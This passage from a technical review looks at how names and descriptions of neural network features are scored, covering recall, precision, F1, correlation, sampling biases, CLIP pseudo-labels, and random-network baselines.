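Most of these statistics need a cut-off above which the feature counts as active, such as the top 5% of its activations. Let $A$ be the set of inputs on which the feature is active and $C$ the set of inputs that contain the concept. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|C|}.$$

Recall is the share of the feature's active inputs that contain the concept. Precision is the share of inputs containing the concept on which the feature is active.

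Oikarinen, Yan and Weng treat the name as a prediction of when the feature will be active. If the feature is treated as a detector for the concept, the two terms swap, because precision normally means the share of a detector's detections that are correct. Papers differ on this, and one influential study from 2015 used "precision" for what is called recall here.

A user study measures only recall if participants just judge whether a feature's name fits the images that activate it most strongly. They never see images that contain the concept but don't activate the feature, so they can't tell when a name is too broad.

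The researchers illustrate this with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The feature is active on the dogs and the cat. The table adds two statistics that combine both kinds of error. Intersection over union (IoU), also called the Jaccard index, is $|A \cap C|/|A \cup C|$, and F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision.

| Name | Recall | Precision | IoU | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
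| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Recall is perfect for both "pet" and "animal", and precision is perfect for "pet", "dog" and "cat". Only IoU and F1 single out "pet", the right name. They always rank names in the same order, because F1 = 2 × IoU/(1 + IoU).

### Deleting labels and adding them

To test statistics on a larger scale, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng started from features with a known or best-matching concept and damaged the concept's labels in two ways:

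- In the *missing-labels test*, each positive label has a 50% chance of deletion. This imitates a name that is too narrow.
- In the *extra-labels test*, random inputs receive positive labels until there are about twice as many as before. This imitates a name that is too broad.

A useful score should fall in both tests. The researchers rescaled each score to run from 0 to 1 and counted the features for which it fell by more than 0.001. To pass, a score had to fall by that much for more than 90% of features, averaged over eight sets of units from vision and language models. It also had to pass with simulated features whose activity matched a concept perfectly.

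*AUC* is the AUROC of the detection test, with ties counting as half. *Inverse AUC* swaps the roles of feature and concept, and gives the probability that the feature is more active on an input with the concept than on one without it. The *mean activation difference* is the feature's average activation on inputs with the concept minus its average on inputs without it. *AUPRC* is the area under the precision-recall curve produced by varying the cut-off for the concept label.

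The table gives the share of real features whose score fell.

| Statistic | Labels deleted | Labels added | Error it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | too broad |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | too broad |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | too narrow |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% | too narrow |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | too narrow |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | both |
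| Rank correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% | both |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | neither |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | neither |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | neither |
| Cosine | 99.5% | 99.3% | neither |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | neither |

Of the 18 statistics, only the last five in the table passed. Randomly deleting labels doesn't change precision on average but moves it up or down by chance, so it fell for about half the features. A relative of CLIP-Dissect's SoftWPMI function passed with some settings and failed with others, particularly when the correction for words that suit almost any picture was weak.

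The cosine in this table compares a feature's activations with the concept labels over many inputs, not a decoder direction with a word embedding, so its pass is no evidence for name similarity. When the researchers added 1 to every activation in a model of bird attributes, this cosine went from one of the best statistics for finding the right names to nearly useless, while the others didn't change. The correlation avoids this problem because it subtracts the averages first. The problem should matter less for SAE features, which are zero on most inputs.

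The researchers describe passing the tests as necessary but not sufficient. F1 and IoU passed on average, but in one of the eight sets, the output units of a scene classifier, deleting labels lowered their scores for only 57% of features. The tests also start from true labels, so they don't show how a statistic behaves when a model supplies wrong ones. They also can't help when two concepts always occur together, as stripes and reeds might in a biased collection of bird photographs. The two concepts then have identical labels, so every statistic must give their names the same score.

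Random deletions and additions might not resemble real naming mistakes, so Oikarinen, Yan and Weng repeated the tests on an image classifier, using real subcategories and broader categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings. The same five statistics passed.

### When broader names compete

A second experiment is closer to the task of choosing a name. The researchers took units whose function they knew, mostly the output units of classifiers, and scored every pairing of a unit with a candidate name. They measured how consistently the right pairings scored higher than the wrong ones, on a scale from about 0 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking.

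Nearly every statistic was close to perfect when tested on the 1,000 output units of an image classifier and the 1,000 class names. Few of these classes contain one another, so two names rarely fit the same unit. The researchers then added 400 broader categories as names and created a unit for each.

| Statistic | Class names only | With broader categories |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.999 | 0.083 |
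| Precision | 0.999 | 0.859 |
| AUC | 0.997 | 0.714 |
| Mean activation difference | 0.999 | 0.187 |
| F1 | 0.999 | 0.876 |
| Correlation | 1.000 | 0.940 |

Recall went from nearly perfect to nearly useless because overlapping names can all get full recall for the same unit. For example, a unit for poodles is active on pictures that each fit the names "poodle", "dog" and "animal". Testing recall only on names that exclude one another would have missed this problem. Real vocabularies are more like the second column, since the 20,000 most common English words include both "dog" and "animal".

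Correlation had the highest average score over ten combinations of model, names and labels (0.877), followed by cosine (0.867), AUPRC (0.841) and F1 (0.814). The label tests predict this ranking only roughly. For example, precision failed a test but scored 0.804, almost as high as F1. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng think that F1 loses information by reducing activations to "active" and "inactive", and that no single cut-off suits every unit. They also caution that output units may differ from the hidden units that people usually want to name.

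### Why rarity matters

Accuracy and AUC fail mainly on rare features. Suppose a feature is active on 100 of 10,000 inputs. The right name fits exactly those 100. A name that is too broad fits those 100 and 100 others, and a name that is too narrow fits only 50 of the 100 active inputs.

| Statistic | Right name | Broad name | Narrow name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
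| Accuracy | 1 | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.995 | 0.75 |
| Inverse AUC | 1 | 0.75 | 0.997 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

The feature is inactive on half of the inputs that fit the broad name, yet the name's accuracy is 0.99 because it correctly excludes 9,800 of the 9,900 inputs where the feature is inactive. AUC is high for the same reason. It compares pairs of one active and one inactive input, and in about 99% of them the name correctly excludes the inactive one. F1 and IoU leave out the inputs where the feature is inactive and the name doesn't fit, so these correct exclusions don't raise the score. Correlation includes those inputs but compares the agreement between the lists with the agreement that their averages alone would produce.

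The effect grows as features become rarer. If the feature were active on 10 inputs and the broad name fitted 20, accuracy would rise to 0.999 and AUC to 0.9995, while F1 and IoU would not change. If the feature were active on 1,000 inputs and the name fitted 2,000, accuracy would be 0.90 and the error would be easier to notice. SAE features are rarely active by design. The average feature in the largest dictionary of Templeton and colleagues is active on fewer than one token in 100,000.

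### Samples that leave out the mistakes

A sound statistic doesn't help if the sample contains none of the name's mistakes. Labelling every input is expensive, so OpenAI's original simulation score used an equal mix of the strongest excerpts and random ones, known as *top-and-random sampling*. (Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, adds that the benchmark lists the top excerpts first, so even their order is a clue.)

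Suppose a researcher scores the broad name from the last table on 25 top inputs and 25 random ones. The feature is active on all the top inputs, so they can't reveal the name's mistakes. Those mistakes make up 1% of all inputs, so 78% of the time the random inputs contain none and the name looks perfect. Sampling this way turns the correlation into something close to recall.

In the label tests of *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, adding extra labels lowered the correlation for 99.9% of features, but for only 60.3% with top-and-random sampling. In the experiment with known units, this sampling lowered the average correlation from 0.877 to 0.661. The most revealing case is the image classifier with 1,000 classes, where top-and-random sampling did almost no harm when only the class names competed (0.999) but lowered the result from 0.940 to 0.437 when broader categories were included. Bricken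 and colleagues and Templeton and colleagues scored their SAE features with a rank correlation on the same kind of sample. That method did worse still, averaging 0.342 over the ten combinations.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) found in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* that poor descriptions could get high simulation scores. In their invented example, a neuron is active only on "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001", so half of what the description covers is wrong. OpenAI's score used five top excerpts and five random ones, so the mistake shows only if a random excerpt mentions 2001. If one excerpt in 1,000 does, the chance of the mistake showing is about 0.5%.

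They then tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons in GPT-2 XL whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each description and write a sentence containing each one, then checked whether the neuron was active on those sentences. To measure recall, they searched a large collection of text for passages that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the description covered them. Average precision was 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero.

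These descriptions were among the project's best-scoring, yet on average the neurons stayed inactive on over a third of the examples that fitted their descriptions, and the descriptions missed half of what activated the neurons. The measured recall may be too low, because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, while the descriptions came from strong activations. The lenient cut-off doesn't explain the low precision, because it makes precision higher. One neuron described as "days of the week", for example, wasn't active on a sentence about Thursday.

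The problem gets worse as SAEs grow and their features become more specific, according to *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Its example is a feature active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" gets a high simulation score, although the feature is inactive on most uses of the word. Measuring precision with GPT-4 was too expensive, so the researchers described features with short word patterns, which a computer can check against large amounts of text. They made each pattern by removing words from the start of a passage for as long as the feature stayed active, then replacing the remaining words that didn't matter with wildcards. Precision is easy to compute for these patterns, but they can express only very simple meanings.

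Detection and fuzzing don't necessarily avoid the problem. Paulo and colleagues scored each feature on 100 active and 100 inactive passages, so inactive passages no longer dominate the accuracy. But if the inactive passages are a random sample, the broad name in the example above wrongly fits only about one of them. Its accuracy and F1 would both be 0.995, although its F1 over all 10,000 inputs is 0.67. Using a better statistic doesn't help, because the sample leaves out most of the errors. To find them, the researcher has to look for inputs that fit the name and check whether the feature is active on them, as Huang and colleagues did.

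*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reports that more than 100 features in its data had the description "plural nouns". A description with a detection score of 0.95 predicts one feature well, but it may predict all the others equally well. If each feature is active on a different subset of plural nouns, the description is too broad for every one of them. The paper also warns that a language model selected for high detection scores will tend to write generic descriptions that suit the whole group.

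Sometimes it isn't clear how broad a description is. Huang and colleagues found the words "related to" in more than 30% of the GPT-4 descriptions. They ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food or just the ingredients of pizza. Another description, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", may or may not include question marks. The same description could therefore get low precision from one scoring model and high precision from another.

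### Why generated pictures favour narrow names

For images, researchers can generate examples of a name instead of searching for them. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) has an image generator draw pictures from a description, then compares the neuron's activations on them with its activations on ordinary photographs. It reports the AUC, called the inverse AUC here, and the difference in mean activation divided by the spread of activations on the photographs. Researchers still use both scores, for example to test *LINE* (2026), a method that names vision neurons with a language model.

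Suppose we test the pet feature this way with 100 generated pictures per name and 1,000 ordinary photographs, five of which show pets. Every picture generated for "dog" or "pet" activates the feature, so both names have an inverse AUC of 0.998. If half the pictures generated for "animal" show other species, its score drops to about 0.75. The test detects that "animal" is too broad but can't distinguish "pet" from the narrower "dog", because pictures of dogs can't show that the feature is also active on cats.

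Oikarinen, Yan and Weng trace this to how the test's pictures are labelled. Generated pictures count as examples of the concept, but ordinary photographs count as non-examples even if they contain it, so some labels are missing. Inverse AUC and the mean activation difference are sensible choices for such data, because a few unlabelled pets among the photographs hardly affect them. But statistics that are insensitive to missing labels also barely penalise names that are too narrow.

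Generated inputs work better when combined with existing text. Huang and colleagues measured precision on generated inputs and recall on existing text, then combined the two into an F1 score. The harmonic mean of AUC and inverse AUC also passed both tests on simulated features, though Oikarinen, Yan and Weng consider such combinations promising rather than established.

### Estimating the correlation from a few labels

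The correlation did best with known units, but calculating it requires a label for every input. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, estimate that paying three people to label all the images for a single neuron and name would cost about $600. A small random sample isn't enough, because if 100 of 10,000 images activate a rare feature, a sample of 90 would contain fewer than one of them on average.

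They use *importance sampling*, drawing more of the images they expect to affect the correlation most. They choose these using the neuron's activations and a rough estimate from SigLIP, an image-text model like CLIP, of which images contain the concept. They then weight each image in inverse proportion to how heavily they oversampled it, so an image that was 50 times more likely to be drawn counts for a fiftieth as much. Top-and-random sampling also favours strong activations but doesn't correct for this. Importance sampling needed about 30 times fewer labels than random sampling for the same accuracy.

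Labelling errors are another difficulty, because the people labelling the images were wrong about 13% of the time. If 100 of 10,000 images contain the concept, that error rate gives about 87 correct positive labels and 1,287 false ones. The researchers therefore weighed each person's answer against the prior probability that the image contained the concept, again using SigLIP. With 90 images and two people per image, evaluating each pair of neuron and name cost $0.72, with an expected error of 12–16%. However, they tested the method on names that suited their neurons well. If a name is much too broad, a sample of 90 images may still include few of the images where the name is wrong.

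The study compared five naming methods on 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers. Linear Explanations, which chooses a name to fit the whole range of a neuron's activations, did best. Its average correlation was 0.19, compared with 0.16 for CLIP-Dissect and about 0.12 for each of the other three. Two of those three have a language model write a description from the images that activate the neuron most strongly, and Oikarinen and colleagues think they scored lower because such descriptions are too specific and vary in quality. Linear Explanations used SigLIP's labels, which may have helped it, but it also came first when SigLIP wasn't used to combine people's answers. The correlations are low partly because of labelling errors, and they come from ordinary neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things. The researchers expect descriptions based on the most strongly activating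 images to do better for SAE features, but they didn't test any.

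## What happens when a related model supplies the labels?

Oikarinen and colleagues could check whether relying on SigLIP had changed their ranking of naming methods, because people had also labelled the images. Many evaluations have no human labels. For example, a researcher might train an SAE on CLIP's image embeddings, name the features with CLIP's text encoder, and score the names against labels from CLIP or a similarly trained model.

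When a related model supplies the labels, a high score shows that several parts of one model agree. That is some evidence that the feature tracks something, since a feature that tracks nothing should show less agreement. But if CLIP confuses two things, the SAE can learn a direction that mixes them, the text encoder can place the wrong word near that direction, and the labels will match that word. Agreement within one model is therefore weaker evidence than agreement with correct labels.

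### Skis and snow

Suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs show snow, 120 show skis, and 60 show both. The other 60 ski pictures show skis in shops, in garages and on car roofs. One feature is active on exactly the snow pictures and another on exactly the ski pictures. A researcher compares their F1 scores to find the feature for "snow".

One labeller marks "snow" on all the snow pictures and also on every ski picture, which makes 60 false labels. A second labeller also makes 60 false labels, but places them at random among the 900 pictures without snow, so only about four are on ski pictures.

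| Labels for "snow" | Snow feature | Skis feature |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| 60 false labels at random | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| 60 false labels, all on skis | 0.77 | 0.86 |

Random errors lower both scores but leave the right feature first. The errors tied to skis put the wrong feature first, even though they are no more numerous. More photographs of the same kind would only make the wrong result more consistent. Correlation is a better statistic, but it also favours the skis feature (0.85 against 0.76). The first labeller marks every picture that activates either feature, so the feature that is active on more pictures comes first. With 80 ski pictures instead of 120, that would have been the snow feature, but only for that reason.

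The same labeller might give the skis feature the right name. If it marks "skis" correctly, that word gets an F1 of 1 and "snow" gets 0.86. The harm comes when "skis" is missing from the vocabulary, or when the researcher starts from a word and looks for a feature that matches it.

CLIP has this kind of weakness. In *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim (2025) cut albatrosses out of 100 photographs and pasted the same birds onto ocean and forest backgrounds. The images' average similarity to the word "albatross" was 0.281 with ocean and 0.252 with forest.

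Backgrounds are probably not the main problem, though. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes only a small fraction of CLIP's classification errors to backgrounds and most of the rest to confusion between similar classes. *From What to How* (2025) reports that CLIP resists misleading correlations better than linear classifiers trained on its embeddings, but handles ambiguous meanings and writing in the picture much less well. A more typical shared error might therefore involve the two meanings of "crane" or a shop sign with the word "snow" on it.

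### Measuring whether the errors are systematic

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, worked out when wrong labels lead to wrong concepts. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model leaves a trained network unchanged and learns a map from its activations to named concepts. If nobody has labelled the concepts, a second model supplies the labels.

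For an image $x$, let $f(x)$ be the network's activations, $c^*(x)$ the true label for a concept, $\tilde c(x)$ the second model's label, and $\hat c(x)$ the output of the learned map. For the usual kinds of map, training on the second model's labels ends when the remaining errors, multiplied by the activations, average out to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat c(x) - \tilde c(x))\, f(x)\big] = 0.$$

The best map for the true labels would meet the same condition with $c^*$ in place of $\tilde c$. To see how far the trained map is from that, split $\hat c - c^*$ into $(\hat c - \tilde c) + (\tilde c - c^*)$. The first part averages out to zero, which leaves

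$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat c(x) - c^*(x))\, f(x)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde c(x) - c^*(x))\, f(x)\big].$$

The right-hand side contains only the labelling errors and the activations. It is zero if the labels are correct or if the errors are unrelated to the activations. The researchers therefore measured the correlation between each concept's labelling errors and each of the network's activations. In the ski example, the false labels have a correlation of 0.68 with the skis feature when they all fall on skis, and −0.04 when they fall at random.

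This measurement requires the true labels. Schmalwasser and colleagues got them from Elements, a set of artificial images of objects such as a red striped square, and from human annotations of bird photographs. They tested labels from CLIP, the image encoder DINOv3, and Grounding DINO, a detector that searches a picture for objects described in words. On both datasets, the errors in all three models' labels had many statistically significant correlations with the activations. When the researchers flipped 40% of the true labels at random, they found no more significant correlations than chance would produce. On Elements, the average correlation was modest, from 0.142 for Grounding DINO to 0.155 for DINOv3.

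The paper gives the example of a labeller that always predicts "sky" and "clouds" together. Its measure would detect this if some activation responded to clouds, but the paper doesn't compare the errors for one concept with those for another. The results show that the errors are systematic, but not how often concepts share them.

The two networks under study, a small one trained on the artificial shapes and an ordinary image classifier, were unrelated to the labellers. Labelling errors can evidently follow visible properties of a picture that an unrelated network also detects. Taking features from a model other than CLIP therefore doesn't remove the problem, though taking them from CLIP itself may well make it worse.

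The researchers also trained concept maps on different labels for Elements, then compared the maps' predictions with those labels and with the truth.

| Labels used in training | Agreement with those labels | Accuracy against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| True labels with 25% random errors | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| CLIP | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| DINOv3 | 0.85 | 0.58 |

Someone who had only the training labels would have ranked the best map last. The classifiers built on the concepts would not have revealed the mistake, because all three were at least 99% accurate. Comparing the concept directions would not have revealed it either, because the best map's directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.02 with the reference directions, which is no better than the other two maps.

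CLIP and DINOv3 may have mislabelled more than 25% of the cases, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the pattern of errors from the effect of their number. Elements is also a hard test for models trained on photographs, and Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute Grounding DINO's failure to find many of the concepts to this mismatch. The drop to 0.56 is therefore probably larger than it would be on ordinary pictures.

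### Checking features against CLIP and against people

Choi and Lim used both kinds of label on the same features. They trained an SAE on the second-to-last layer of CLIP's image encoder to find biases in image collections. For example, about three quarters of ImageNet's pictures of leatherback turtles include a beach. Before looking for such biases, they had to show that the features' activations indicate which concepts are present.

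For the human check, they used six datasets with labels for objects, textures, backgrounds, facial attributes, emotions and actions. For each attribute, they found the feature that predicted it best on the training images, then tested that feature on new ones. The average F1 was 0.72 and the average AUPRC 0.76. F1 was highest for objects, at 0.83, and lowest for emotions, at 0.55. When they instead had a model caption the images and searched the captions for the attribute, the average F1 was 0.58 at best.

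For the other check, they compared each feature's activation with CLIP's similarity between the picture and the attribute's name. The average correlation was 0.71. This is much weaker evidence than the human result, although the two look about equally good. They used only pictures on which the feature was active, so missing half the examples of its concept would not lower a feature's score. They also sorted the pictures by activation, divided them into 100 groups, and correlated the groups' averages. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual pictures. If the relationship is linear and each group contains 50 pictures, a correlation of only 0.14 across single pictures is enough to produce 0.71 across groups.

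The features and the similarities both come from CLIP, so if CLIP confuses skis with snow, that could raise both the activation and the similarity and improve the correlation. Unlike yes-or-no labels, though, the check can test whether stronger activation goes with a closer match to the word. It also works for any word.

The two checks give different results for which concepts the features track best. Objects had the highest F1 but the lowest rank correlation with CLIP (0.45), while backgrounds had a rank correlation of 0.91 and a slightly lower F1 of 0.78. Some of this difference may be noise, because the object dataset has few pictures per class. The human check is better evidence that the features track what people mean by the attributes, but it doesn't test the features' names, because the researchers used the human labels to choose the features.

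Choi and Lim were aware that CLIP might be biased. To separate a class's essential features from its usual surroundings, they measured how CLIP's similarity changed when they hid a feature's region or kept only that region. In the albatross test, this correctly ranked the seabird feature above both backgrounds. They also repeated the sorting with three versions of CLIP trained on different data, and the versions agreed almost perfectly (a Cohen's kappa of 0.875, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The results are therefore unlikely to depend on a quirk of one dataset, but three models trained for the same task can still make the same mistake.

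### Training towards the score

Kulkarni and colleagues used CLIP for training as well as scoring. They score a whole SAE's interpretability by averaging the CLIP-Dissect scores of its features. They kept about 30,000 of their SAE's 65,536 features, then added two or three thousand new units, one for each word on a user's list that those features didn't cover. They trained each new unit to match CLIP's predictions of which pictures its word fits. They call the result a *concept bottleneck SAE*.

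They chose which features to keep based on the sum of the interpretability score and a *steering score*. To get the steering score, they set one feature to a high value inside the image encoder of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, and asked LLaVA to describe a blank white image in one word. The score is the similarity in meaning between that word and the feature's name. In the version shown here, all other features were set to zero.

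| Features | Interpretability score | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.154 | 0.198 |
| Discarded | 0.084 | 0.144 |
| Kept | 0.238 | 0.263 |
| New units | 0.323 | 0.231 |
| Kept and new together | 0.244 | 0.261 |

The interpretability score rose from 0.154 to 0.244, and nearly all of the increase came from discarding features. The kept features are unchanged and average 0.238, and the new units add only 0.006. Discarding low-scoring features raises the average of any score, whether or not the score measures meaning.

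The new units have the highest interpretability score, but they were trained to match CLIP's predictions for a word, and the score measures how well they match CLIP's similarities for that word. When the researchers left out the SAE and kept only trained units, the score rose to 0.308, which they attribute to training every concept directly for the score.

As a precaution, the researchers trained with a small version of CLIP, scored with a larger one, and repeated the scoring with five models from other families, such as SigLIP. The score rose by 51–58% each time, so the gain isn't peculiar to one model. But all these models learned to match pictures with text, so they could share CLIP's errors. The monosemanticity score, which measures whether a feature's pictures resemble one another without using words, also rose, from 0.517 to 0.556. This evidence of coherence is more independent, but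 it doesn't test whether the names are right.

Steering provides the best evidence against circularity, because the units were not trained on LLaVA's answers. The new units scored 0.231, compared with 0.198 for the original SAE, so they do influence the output in a way related to their names. The kept features scored even higher, but the researchers had selected them partly for how well they steered. The new units were best at matching CLIP's labels but only second best at steering, which suggests that matching the labels more closely doesn't necessarily increase a unit's influence on the output.

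The reply is limited, partly because LLaVA receives its pictures through CLIP's image encoder, and part of the training also pushed the new units' effect on the embedding towards CLIP's predictions. A second version of the experiment took its features from DINOv2, an encoder trained without text. The interpretability score rose by 50%, but the steering scores rose by only about 7%. The scales differ, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the largest gain was again on the measure closest to the training target. Steering also depends heavily on the model that receives the features. Across 1,329 concepts, the steering scores in LLaVA correlated at only 0.06 with those in an image generator.

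Human labels for a sample of the new units would directly test whether those units are active on the right pictures, which even perfect steering wouldn't show. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the accuracy of CLIP-Dissect, and expect better image-text models to improve it.

### When are model labels good enough?

The argument for pseudo-labels is mainly practical. Having people label every image costs hundreds of dollars for each neuron and name, whereas a model can label the same images for thousands of words, including words that no annotated dataset contains. The labels may also be good enough for some purposes. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) found that labels from image-text models can differ from expert annotations, depending on the task.

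Evidence from language models suggests that using a labeller from a different family only partly reduces the risk of repeating the original model's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same mistakes, and that the overlap is substantially higher between models that share a developer or architecture and between models that are individually accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that errors become more alike as models become more capable, so a panel of several strong models may be less independent than it looks. These findings apply directly to automated interpretability for text, where one language model writes a description and the same or a similar model often scores it.

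Replacing CLIP with a model that answers questions about pictures introduces other weaknesses. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into material that such models were judging. The models often missed the errors, in some cases more than half the time, and had particular trouble with spatial relations and with how objects and attributes were combined.

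People therefore still need to check a small sample of the labels, and measuring the error rate isn't enough. Suppose they check 80 of the 160 pictures marked "snow" in the ski example. They will find about 30 false labels with either labeller, but all 30 of those pictures show skis with the first labeller and only about two do with the second. The checkers have to record which features are active on the mislabelled pictures, as Schmalwasser and colleagues did with their correlations. They should also check pictures that the labeller left unmarked, to find any snow it missed.

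Human labels can also improve the pseudo-labels. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) uses an image-text model's embeddings to spread expert annotations from a small portion of a dataset to the rest. This method predicted concepts substantially more accurately than methods that used only the model's labels, and its accuracy kept improving as experts added annotations.

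## Do random features and unread descriptions score lower?

A *null baseline* is the score a feature gets when it is deliberately made meaningless, for example by giving it a random direction or another feature's description. Researchers can find this score without labels. For name similarity, a short calculation gave a baseline of about 0.13 for a random direction and 20,000 random words. Researchers have to find the baselines for activation proxies by experiment, because these proxies depend on the text, the network and the scoring model together.

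### What a null baseline can show

Suppose the descriptions of an SAE's features have an average detection accuracy of 0.85, where guessing gives 0.50. A researcher shuffles the descriptions among the features, and the average falls to 0.52. The researcher then trains another SAE in the same way on a network with random weights, and its features, with descriptions of their own, score 0.83. (These numbers are invented.)

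Each baseline randomizes only one part of the procedure. Shuffling the descriptions shows that the scoring model relied on their content. The random network shows that a score of 0.83 is possible without any learning in the network. Whether 0.85 is a good score therefore depends on what the researcher wants to conclude from it.

| Baseline | Made random | Left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Random model | the network's weights | text, SAE training, description writing |
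| Random dictionary | some or all of the SAE's weights | text, trained network, description writing |
| Shuffled description | which description goes with which feature | text, trained network, SAE |

If a baseline scores nearly as high as the original it is compared with, the score may be insensitive to meaning, or the parts of the baseline that were left unchanged may still carry meaning. Most of the disagreement about the experiments below is over which explanation is right.

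### Transformers with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried the first baseline on transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. They trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open models, at five sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each size they compared the trained model with four altered versions:

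- *Re-randomised*: random numbers replace all the weights, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights in each matrix.
- *Re-randomised except embeddings*: the same, but the model keeps its trained tables for turning tokens into vectors and back.
- *Step 0*: the model has the weights it started with, before any training.
- *Noise control*: the model is fully trained, but every token enters it as a fresh random vector, so the word "small" looks different each time it occurs.

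The researchers drew 100 features from each SAE, had Llama 3.1 70B write descriptions, and scored them mainly by fuzzing. In Pythia-6.9B, the trained model's AUROC overlapped with those of the three models with random weights. Only the noise control stayed near 0.5. The paper plots these averages but doesn't give their values. Among the individual features in its appendix, sixteen from the trained model scored between 0.63 and 0.99, while four control features from early layers scored between 0.46 and 0.57.

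The scores overlapped less in small models, where the random versions scored relatively low. This fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, who found a clear difference between a trained and a random one-layer transformer. Training the SAEs on ten times as much text or using other dictionary sizes gave similar results. On Pythia-1B, Heap and colleagues also tried a tiny SAE with twice as many features as the layer has activations and only four active at a time. It reconstructed the activations much worse than the standard SAE, but its interpretability scores were similar.

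Karvonen and colleagues made the same comparison on Pythia-1B with the SAEBench suite. SAEs for the trained model scored only slightly higher on automated interpretability than SAEs for the random model. The random model's SAEs scored higher on one of the metrics based on removing features, but the researchers warn that this comparison may be misleading because classifiers trained on a random model's activations are less accurate even before any features are removed.

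### Why random networks have describable features

One feature from a model with random weights and trained embeddings is active on the word "small", and its description mentions adjectives of size. Another is active on "tasks", and a feature from Pythia-6.9B at step 0 is active on "trainers". Random layers scramble the vector for "small" in much the same way each time, so an SAE can find the result and a language model can describe it.

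A short calculation shows why scrambling preserves this structure. Suppose an input vector is a sum of a few directions plus some noise, $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and $z$ is a list of mostly zero strengths. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z + W\varepsilon.$$

The directions are now the columns of $WD$, but $z$ hasn't changed, so the same few things are present in the same amounts. An SAE that could find them before has a reasonable chance of finding them afterwards.

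Real transformers also contain steps that aren't matrix multiplications. Heap and colleagues therefore passed artificial data through a small random network with a ReLU step. The outputs were fairly easy to rebuild from a few active features even when the inputs were pure noise, so a random network may also create some of the sparse structure. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

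A feature for "small" in a random network is coherent, and a description that mentions adjectives of size roughly fits it, so a high fuzzing score for it isn't a mistake. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, which could almost be read as praise for the method. Fuzzing scores also fall to chance in the noise control, where tokens have no consistent representation, so fuzzing does measure something.

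The experiment shows that we can't infer from a high average score that the model has learned something interesting, or that the SAE has found it. Heap and colleagues add that trained models may well have features that random ones lack, but the average doesn't reveal them.

### A measure that did separate them

To look for such features, the researchers measured how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens. Let $p_v$ be the share of a feature's total activation, over its strongest examples, that falls on token $v$. The *token entropy* is

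$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v.$$

A feature that is active only on "small" has an entropy of 0. If a deadline feature divides its activation equally among "due", "deadline", "expires" and "closes", its entropy is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits.

In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers combine words into more abstract ideas. In the random models, it tended to stay low. The noise control had high entropy in every layer because its features were active on words with nothing in common. Someone who judged SAEs by entropy alone would therefore rank the control above the trained model.

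Entropy is useful only together with the fuzzing score. In the random models, the more tokens a feature was active on, the worse its description tended to fit. The trained model had some features that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. The random baseline didn't reproduce these features, and an average over 100 features hides them.

Entropy can also miss features of interest. One feature in layer 8 of the trained model is active almost entirely on "you", so its entropy is very low and it looks like a simple detector for one token. But its description specifies "you" in advice and instructions, and if that is right, the feature also depends on context. Heap and colleagues therefore present entropy as a first attempt, not as a direct measure of abstractness.

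### Dictionaries with frozen parts

A trained network contains plenty of structure, so the SAE could still be contributing very little. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by keeping the network intact and preventing parts of the SAE from learning. They tried three baselines:

- *Frozen decoder*: the decoder directions are random and never change, while the encoder learns.
- *Frozen encoder*: the encoder's vectors are random and never change, while the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.
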